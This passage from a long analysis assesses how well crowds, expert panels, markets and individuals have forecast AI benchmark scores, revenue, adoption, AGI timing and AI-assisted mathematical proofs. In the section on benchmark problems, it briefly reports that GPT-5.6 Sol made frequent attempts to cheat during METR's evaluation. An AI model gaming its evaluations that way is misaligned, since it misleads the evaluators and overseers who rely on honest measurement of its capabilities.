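The tournament also supports averaging forecasts. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, that is the gap between the middle forecaster and one who beats 84% of the others. A researcher with no record would therefore have done better to use the median than a typical participant's forecast, or than their own if they were typical.

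But the median did not beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change. Individual forecasters didn't beat either one. The institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. So the result doesn't prove that a trend line forecasts AI as well as a crowd does. Still, a crowd that beats individual forecasters won't necessarily beat a researcher who extrapolates carefully.

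The correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100 were also all close to zero.

### A survey of people close to AI

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the coming year in AI for a survey by AI Digest, which publishes a monthly AI newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the results. Respondents came mostly through the newsletter and posts on X. Some 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. As a group, they were junior, close to the field and expected fast progress, which made them very unlike the superforecasters.

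The table shows their median forecasts. For the numerical questions, the last column gives the share of respondents whose 80% interval contained the result. The risk levels come from OpenAI's framework for judging how dangerous its models are.

| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
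| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Cybersecurity risk rises to medium | low | 60% chance | yes | – |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to high | medium | 30% chance | yes | – |
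| Autonomy risk rises to medium | low | 65% chance | yes | – |
| Persuasion risk rises to high | medium | 40% chance | void; OpenAI dropped the category | – |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than in 2022. The median was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, but the crowd still expected 57% of the improvement that occurred, compared with 13% for MATH in the Hypermind contest. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the reported result was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error.

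Adding a fixed amount to every forecast to correct for this crowd's pessimism would hardly have helped. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was 6.5 points too low on average, but adding 6.5 points to each one would have reduced the average miss only from 10.1 points to 9.8.

Some of the accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. A third of the forecasters on the leaderboard had already answered. Epoch AI found that the median before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result and the median after it about 10% too high. The pooled forecast of 40% was nearly perfect because these errors offset each other. Averaging relies on such offsetting, but here it occurred because the survey happened to span the announcement. A site that discounted old forecasts would have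 displayed something close to the later median, which was less accurate than the pooled forecast.

OpenAI's own tests gave o3 a score of about 25%, but Epoch AI, whose results settled the question, never got it above 18.7%. People who forecast after the announcement were therefore extrapolating from a starting figure that was too high by Epoch's measure.

The respondents' intervals were better calibrated than those in 2021. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result. But this covers only five outcomes. Only about two in five respondents gave an interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The OSWorld share may also predate the correction.

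The crowd did less well on questions about risk levels than on benchmarks. Three of these questions resolved, all yes. The median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65% had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to all three. Many respondents doubted that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, one of the ways to reach OpenAI's high risk level.

The largest miss was on revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8 times, to $30.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected it to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the error. The respondents expected human-level AI within a few years, but they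 underestimated how fast AI companies would grow and expected far more public alarm than there was.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later were about equally accurate on the benchmarks. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. A good benchmark record in this survey is therefore no reason to trust someone's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

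### Expert panels and markets in 2025 and 2026

The LEAP panel is larger and more senior than the AI Digest crowd. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts who answer monthly surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* acknowledged.

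A reader's comment on that report makes the miss look smaller. The hard set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added two to the total. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average has about a one in six chance of solving five or more of the 15 by luck. The question was about the best score of any model, and companies keep testing new ones, so lucky results raise the record. Forecasters should have allowed for that, so the comment helps explain the jump but does less to excuse the forecast.

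The score may have gone higher. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a best result of 53% at the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15 if the result came from the same set. Todd sits on the LEAP panel and checked several of its forecasts in October 2026. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists'. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

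The AI Digest crowd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. The LEAP panel began in mid-2025 and had months more evidence, yet most of its members expected a lower score even for the end of 2026. This is the clearest sign so far that a crowd's make-up matters as much as its size or seniority.

Forecasts of time horizons show a similar pattern. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, almost eight months before the end of the year, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos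 Preview.

The trend those medians imply can be calculated, because the survey opened 255 days before the end of the year and METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | 80% horizon at the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to 2025 | 3.5 hours |
| 118 days | since 2024, as Cotra used it | 6.7 hours |
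| 89 days | since 2024, on METR's 2026 task suite | 10.9 hours |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts almost exactly matched the oldest and slowest trend, though they may have reached that number another way, such as by assuming a faster trend and allowing for a slowdown. A researcher looking at the median in April could have done this calculation in a minute and seen that the panel expected slower progress than the most recent two years of data showed. Cotra's January forecast had run into the same problem within weeks. Faisal reported that by November the best models could manage tasks of about a working week, so the LEAP medians are very unlikely to hold.

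Manifold traders seem to have done better. Manifold ran markets on some questions from AI Digest's second survey, which covers 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the survey, which closed on 25 January. The survey's questions settle at the end of December. The median trader expected a doubling time in 2026 of a little under four months, and by November METR's estimate was about 3.6 months. Another Manifold market, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, was about an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. In March its prices implied a median of about 172 and a 14% chance of 180 or more. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave the record as 174. Two questions are very few, and both markets could still move before they settle, but traders in neither market were betting on the slow trend.

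### Why most crowds were too low

The forecasts were too low partly because progress came in jumps. A single result in June 2022 produced the jump on MATH, and o3 produced the one on FrontierMath within a month of that benchmark's release. Forecasters can't be expected to predict the date of a breakthrough, but a good forecast would have allowed for one by giving more probability to high scores. A similar jump had already happened on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, where the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who had collected a few such cases in 2021 would have given a score of 50% on MATH more than a negligible chance.

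Forecasting platforms can make forecasts too narrow. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant, later estimated a 40% chance that a freer interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. On MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety's forecast had no such limit and was also too low. The interface therefore explains some of the narrowness on MMLU but little of the miss on MATH.

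Old forecasts and old data contributed to some of the errors. The AI Digest respondents who answered before o3 were too low on FrontierMath, and the survey's old revenue figure pulled its revenue forecast down. But Prieto found no sign that Metaculus did worse when questions took longer to resolve after closing. The LEAP panel answered the time-horizon question within a three-week window, so few of its forecasts could have been more than three weeks old.

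A more general mistake is to extrapolate benchmark scores in a straight line. Todd admits not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose the odds of solving a problem grow by the same factor, about 4.5, every year. A score of 5% becomes 19% after one year, 51% after two and 83% after three. A forecaster who sees the first 14-point gain and expects another will predict 33% for the second year, which is 18 points too low, even though AI progress hasn't sped up. The same mistake makes forecasts too high near the top of the scale, which may be why many people expected SWE-bench Verified to reach about 90%.

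Todd's other explanation is specific to the last two years. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's own forecasts fell about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That is a sensible way to hedge on a single question, but if the fast trend continues, those forecasts will all be too low.

The make-up of the crowd is probably the main reason some aggregates were more accurate than others. The AI Digest respondents knew the field and had likely heard of the benchmarks they were asked about, and their median was close on most of them. The LEAP experts, who include economists and policy researchers as well as scientists, were much too low on comparable questions. The comparison is imperfect because the groups answered at different times and about different end dates, and the AI Digest respondents chose to take part in a survey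 about things they cared about. They also leaned toward expecting fast progress, which would have made their forecasts too high in a slow year.

A panel's median can also hide the forecasters who were right. A quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the spread in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A researcher who sees only the median therefore sees a forecast that many panel members would reject.

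Most of the past errors trace back to the rise of language models in 2022, reasoning models in late 2024 and the faster trend that followed, so they count as a few failures rather than dozens. But before deferring to a crowd that has missed in the same direction on several such events, a researcher should convert its median forecast into a growth rate and compare that with the recent rate. If the forecast implies a slowdown and the forecasters' comments don't explain why, the researcher has good grounds to keep most of the weight on the trend.

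### What further scoring could settle

The second AI Digest survey and the first large group of LEAP questions will resolve at the end of 2026. If the AI Digest crowd is again close on benchmarks, its 2025 result will look less like luck, especially if its accuracy doesn't depend on errors in forecasts made before and after a single model release canceling out. If the crowd's forecasts are much too low, knowing the field is less of an advantage than the 2025 results suggest.

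Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can test whether some forecasters are consistently more accurate than others, which separate surveys can't do. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and see what else they believe. If the same people are accurate each time, weighting their forecasts more heavily should beat the median, as it did in the Good Judgment Project. If a different group is accurate each time, the high forecasts were mostly guesses that happened to fit a year of fast progress.

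If one group is closer to the truth than another on 60% of questions, a study needs about 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing this with a statistically significant result. The XPT had 38 settled questions spread over several subjects, and its AI questions were far from independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with the organisers tracking each forecaster's accuracy. Such tournaments would be more useful if the organisers also recorded a plain trend extrapolation before each question opened. The XPT's comparison with simple algorithms was the most informative test any of these studies ran, but it covered too few AI questions to show whether a crowd improves on trend extrapolation in forecasting AI.

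Problems with the benchmarks themselves are making forecast accuracy harder to judge. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure as they improved. Forecasters on such questions are partly predicting what evaluators will decide to count, so an aggregate could be wrong about a benchmark result but right about AI capabilities, or right about the result but wrong about capabilities.

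The remaining XPT questions on AI resolve in 2030 or later. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The results will show whether people who are accurate five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks from those who are less accurate, which the short-run questions could not.

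## Forecasts of real-world effects and distant events

Benchmark scores don't directly measure most of what people want to know about AI, such as how much faster programmers will work, how likely AI is to contribute to a disaster, or when machines will be able to do most jobs. There is much less evidence of how well crowds forecast these outcomes, and many of the questions won't resolve for decades. Most crowds guessed too low on benchmarks, but the results so far don't support raising every other forecast as well.

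### Two misses in opposite directions

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by METR's Joel Becker and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

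The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, economists whom METR consulted expected 39%, and machine-learning experts expected 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Averaging these forecasts would not have helped, because they all erred in the same direction. The experts may have assumed that the large speed-ups found in earlier experiments on short, self-contained programming exercises would carry over to big projects that the programmers already knew very well. The programmers came closest, but even they got the sign wrong, both before and after doing the work. A researcher who trusted personal experience over the experts would also have been wrong.

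METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered the data unreliable and thought the real gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to join a study that might require them to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it. The experts' forecasts were badly wrong about early 2025 but may have been closer to the truth a year later. Such an error of timing matters a great deal when planning next quarter's work but little when planning for 2030.

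In another 2025 study, experts underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median specialist put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a team of top specialists on a demanding test. Most specialists expected AI to do this in 2030 at the earliest, but by April 2025, within months of the survey, testers found that a model already had.

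Someone who deferred to the 0.3% was relying on an outdated forecast. The same specialists had already put the risk at 1.5% if the threshold was met, so a researcher who knew the test result could have used that figure instead. Splitting the work this way is useful because the researcher supplies the fact about AI, which they can check, and defers on the consequences, which they know less about. One limitation is that people don't always revise their beliefs as they said they would. The specialists may also have pictured a world in 2030 with better defences, and they thought safeguards could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

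The evidence does not establish that crowds underestimate what AI can do but overestimate its real-world effects. The AI Digest crowd's largest miss in 2025 was on a real-world effect, AI companies' revenue, which it put far too low. The evidence that crowds overestimate such effects is one trial of 16 programmers. The specialists' miss was closer to a benchmark error than to an error about the world, since the threshold was a test score and nobody has measured whether the yearly risk changed. A researcher therefore has no good estimate of which way to correct a crowd's forecast of real-world effects.

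### Forecasts of adoption

LEAP's panellists have made many forecasts about how people will use AI, most of which resolve in 2027 or later. For now, a researcher can only check whether the forecasts make sense. One simple check is to convert them into growth rates.

In late 2024, autonomous vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. The median expert forecast 7.3% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, which implies that the share would triple every year until 2027 and then grow by about 40% a year. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helps run LEAP, gave medians of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which implies that the share would double every year. He thought other forecasters had given too little weight to the cost of building the vehicles and to regulation, which companies must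 deal with city by city. The two forecasts are close for 2030, but the experts' forecast for 2027 is more than three times his. The 2027 result could therefore show which path was more realistic even if both forecasts for 2030 are right.

Superforecasters sometimes predict larger effects from AI than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs by 2040, compared with 25% for the median expert and 15% for the median member of the public. For electricity, superforecasters gave the lower forecast, expecting AI to use 10% of US consumption by 2040, while experts expected 12%. So a general assumption that superforecasters are sceptical about AI is too crude for deciding whether to adjust their forecasts.

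Some forecasts of adoption also rest on poor starting figures. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The survey gave respondents a baseline of 2%, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that a later version of the source put the figure at about 4.1%. Respondents who thought in multiples were forecasting a ninefold rise, which would give 37% from the better baseline. Those who thought about a plausible level for 2030 might still say 18%. The median doesn't show which kind of respondent was more common, so researchers can't correct it with confidence.

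### How far the median date moves

The longest-running source of distant forecasts is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. The group asks some people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

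| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. The researchers also asked for dates in two ways. Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance, and others gave the chance within a fixed number of years, such as 20. The second format tends to produce later dates. A researcher who wants to defer to "the expert median" from these surveys therefore first has to choose a wording, and that choice affects the date much more than AI progress between 2016 and 2023 did.

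The forecast date for AI to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey was a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey was about a year after it. It is reasonable to revise a forecast after surprising evidence, but the 2022 respondents had very little idea how soon such evidence would come. Todd pointed out in an earlier review that they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Errors of a few years on near-term milestones don't show how wrong a forecast decades ahead will be, but they are a reason to doubt that the 2060 median was based on much knowledge.

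LEAP uses a more carefully selected panel and a stricter definition. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks. A footnote to the results gives a different definition, based on top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

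Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute asked for the probability of that, and then for the year if it happened. The median answers were 80% for the first question and, for the second, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, in about 2057. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from different people's answers. A researcher who compares an unconditional median of 2035 with 2050 understates the disagreement by about seven years.

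The panel's forecasts of time horizons are hard to reconcile with recent trends. The median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. Experts had also forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, which over the four years to the end of 2030 is one doubling every 39 months. The superforecasters' forecasts work out to one every 20 months, while the slowest trend METR has measured is one every seven months. The panel may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, but an expert who expected one in software would probably also expect AGI later. A researcher who thinks the slowdown is unlikely therefore has grounds to discount the 2050 median for AGI as well.

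The upward revision since 2025 is in AI's expected impact, because the institute had not previously asked the panel this AGI question. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, closing about half of the gap between the two groups. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The institute will never score this question because it regards the answer as inherently subjective, so researchers can learn what the panel believes but not how accurate its answers are.

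### Forecasting what a panel will say

The 2025 report misstated one of LEAP's most quoted numbers. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI could write a prize-winning novel and compress years of research into days or weeks. But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" from three descriptions as the best match for progress to date. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the difference on the Effective Altruism Forum, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger there, explained why it mattered.

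Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress will be rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36%, although the expert's belief is 23%. If the institute used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

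By the same calculation, an expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would put the chance of rapid progress at only about 4%. Respondents probably didn't do this arithmetic. They had to read three long scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted to answering the simpler question about the chance of rapid progress. The 23% is therefore a mixture of answers to different questions.

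The institute corrected the wording of its report and defended the design. Its researchers wanted a question they could score, and people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count a panel's votes. Ezra Karger, a co-author, also argued that the panel's view is more trustworthy than any individual's. Even if one expert would call any amount of progress rapid, it is still useful to know what that expert expects the others to say. Karger added that the dispute did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

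The reply is convincing about scoring and the rest of the report, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what experts believe about AI. As titotal pointed out, one person might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognise it, while another might answer 50% because they think the panel will vote at random. titotal recommended asking for the probability directly, as well as asking a version that can be scored. Until the institute does so, a researcher should not put the 23% into any formula for combining probabilities.

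Bouchard also pointed out that even the "slow" scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while the Metaculus community's median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. A panellist who expects less than the "slow" scenario has nothing lower to choose, and reading three ambitious scenarios may have raised the panel's idea of normal progress. For software, by contrast, the "moderate" scenario has AI able to do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and by November 2026 the best models already succeeded about half the time on METR's tasks of about that length. If robots lag behind the scenarios and software runs ahead of them, the panel in 2030 may have to choose between three descriptions that all fit badly.

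For the institute's AGI question, panellists similarly forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This question is clearer because they gave a probability for a definite event. But a majority could take years to agree, or could agree too early, and some panellists probably allowed for that while others didn't. A researcher's own model usually forecasts when AI will acquire an ability, so part of any gap between its date and 2050 may come from panellists' expectations about when people will change their minds.

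### A mathematical prize, years early

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it.

| Forecast | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
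|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Most optimistic quarter of experts | – | 50% or more | 81% or more |
| Least optimistic quarter of experts | – | 10% or less | 30% or less |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar medians. On Metaculus, a stricter version of the question required an AI system working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the question's 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of a result before 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024).

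On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the LEAP survey closed, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that Lean, a program that checks proofs, had verified it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that work on Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

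Even people with the best inside information were surprised. OpenAI gave its new model all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

The panel's forecasts implied roughly a one-in-twenty chance of a proof by 8 September 2026. Spreading the median expert's 10% evenly over the period to the end of 2027 gives about 4%. That may be unfair to the panel, because the prize rules lowered the forecasts for the early years. The Clay institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. If the experts' 20% for 2030 meant a 20% chance of a proof by the end of 2028 that the institute would then accept, spreading it evenly gives about 6% by September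 2026.

When well-calibrated forecasters give events a 5% chance, about one in twenty of those events happens, so a single one isn't enough to conclude that the panel is miscalibrated. The second proof adds less evidence than it seems to. Both results came within 73 days of each other from the same rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability, so they are closer to one surprise than two. An early proof also doesn't make 60% by 2040 a bad forecast. If that question resolves yes, the median expert's Brier score on it will be 0.16, better than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

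The proofs are better evidence about which panellists to listen to. If the 2030 question resolves yes, the most optimistic quarter will have given that outcome at least five times the probability that the least optimistic quarter gave it. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should then be about 83% confident in the optimists, at least on questions about mathematics. The same result would favour Mayland's 40% forecast over the median expert's 20% by a factor of two.

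The reasons behind the forecasts matter more than the numbers. Some forecasters gave low chances because the prize rules take years to satisfy, and the proofs don't count against those forecasts. Others doubted that AI could do original mathematics at all. One mathematician on the panel wrote that the AI of the time could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. Forecasters who expected that limit to last should change their minds a lot. Two panellists who said 20% could therefore deserve very different amounts of trust now, and a researcher who saw only the median couldn't tell them apart.

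Mayland's most important evidence was a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis that his company, Google DeepMind, was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Mayland was surprised that other panellists didn't seem to give it the same weight, and he suspected that some had never seen it. Forecasters with low estimates mostly left it out or dismissed it as a company's boast, and one cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to contribute. Hassabis's timing was close, although another company succeeded first. The median expert's estimate of 20% combined the views of people who had weighed his statement with those of people who hadn't. An average underuses this kind of private information.

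The question's resolution may also not match what happened. LEAP's criteria require credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, have found a solution. The institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem "has apparently been settled". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on 4 December 2026, it called the Riemann announcement historic but stressed that mathematicians still had to understand the proof, and said that its evaluation would remain unhurried. The Riemann proof is a library of about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain it.

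If LEAP's organisers accept these statements as credible reports, the question of whether AI will solve a Millennium Problem by 2027 resolves yes. If they wait for the institute's formal conditions, as Mayland assumed they would, it resolves no, because the two-year wait can't end before September 2028. Mayland's 2% would then score almost perfectly, even though AI had solved one a year earlier. He was right to read the rules closely, but a researcher who used his 2% as an estimate of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misled. Anyone who borrows a forecast should therefore read its resolution criteria too.

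The LEAP panel answered its AGI question in April and May 2026, before either proof. By Christensen's standard, a researcher can discount the 2050 median for this reason without assuming anything about who is right, since the panellists would accept that they lacked important news. It is harder to say how much to discount it, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check the answers in mathematics, but LEAP's definition of AGI includes every mainly non-physical occupation, from law to management, where a computer usually can't check the work.

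### Whether short-term skill carries over

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that good short-term forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. They become good by forecasting, checking the result and adjusting, and nobody can repeat that cycle many times with questions that take 20 years to resolve. They may also pick up habits that work only over short periods. For example, expecting things to change slowly is a good rule for the next six months but could be a bad one for the next 20 years, and forecasters may not notice that they are using it.

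Sempere gives an example of how a good record can mislead. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years on average to happen, and until then forecasters who say 0% have a better record than those who say 2%. The chance of ten years without the catastrophe is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82%, so a tournament that selected forecasters after ten years would favour the wrong ones about four times out of five. Sempere adds that today's forecasters built their skills in a period of relatively slow technological change.

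Forecasters with good short-term records also disagree about the long term. Sempere's group was fairly confident that AI would transform the world, while the superforecasters in the XPT were much more doubtful. Both groups had excellent records, so the disagreement must come from something those records don't measure. The XPT found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on catastrophic risk.

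The best reply to Larsen came from a commenter, who argued that a lack of feedback weakens the researcher's own views too. Some general forecasting habits should also transfer, such as checking base rates, reading definitions closely and avoiding overconfidence. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four platforms, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 subject areas, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential ones. The analysis also didn't cover forecasts made decades ahead, and most questions about transformative AI are both distant and consequential.

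In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following five, ten and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage.

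If that pattern holds for AI, short-run results can show which group to trust on distant questions about the same subject. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on the XPT's AI benchmarks, which is a reason to prefer their later forecasts of what AI will be able to do. No comparable record exists for AI's effects on jobs, growth or safety, and since economists and machine-learning experts misjudged METR's trial, there is little reason to assume that such a record would favour specialists. For LEAP's AGI date, the choice between the two groups hardly matters because their medians are only three years apart.

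## Whether individual models have done better

The crowds' poor record on AI benchmarks is a reason for researchers to prefer their own models only if those models did better on the same questions. Few people have published scorable forecasts from their own models. The best of these forecasts did about as well as the best crowd and better than the weaker ones, but several made the same mistakes as the crowds.

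### Steinhardt's forecasts with and without the crowd

Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the 2021 Hypermind contest, thought the crowd's forecast for the MATH benchmark was too high but deferred to it anyway. The forecast was almost 38 points too low. Deferring helped him because his own guess was even lower, but it couldn't help much when both forecasts were too low.

On 17 July 2022 he published his distributions for MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023, along with his reasoning. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd's distributions on the same day were similar but a little higher, and he judged that the crowd had done slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters, who had four more weeks of information, did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their distribution.

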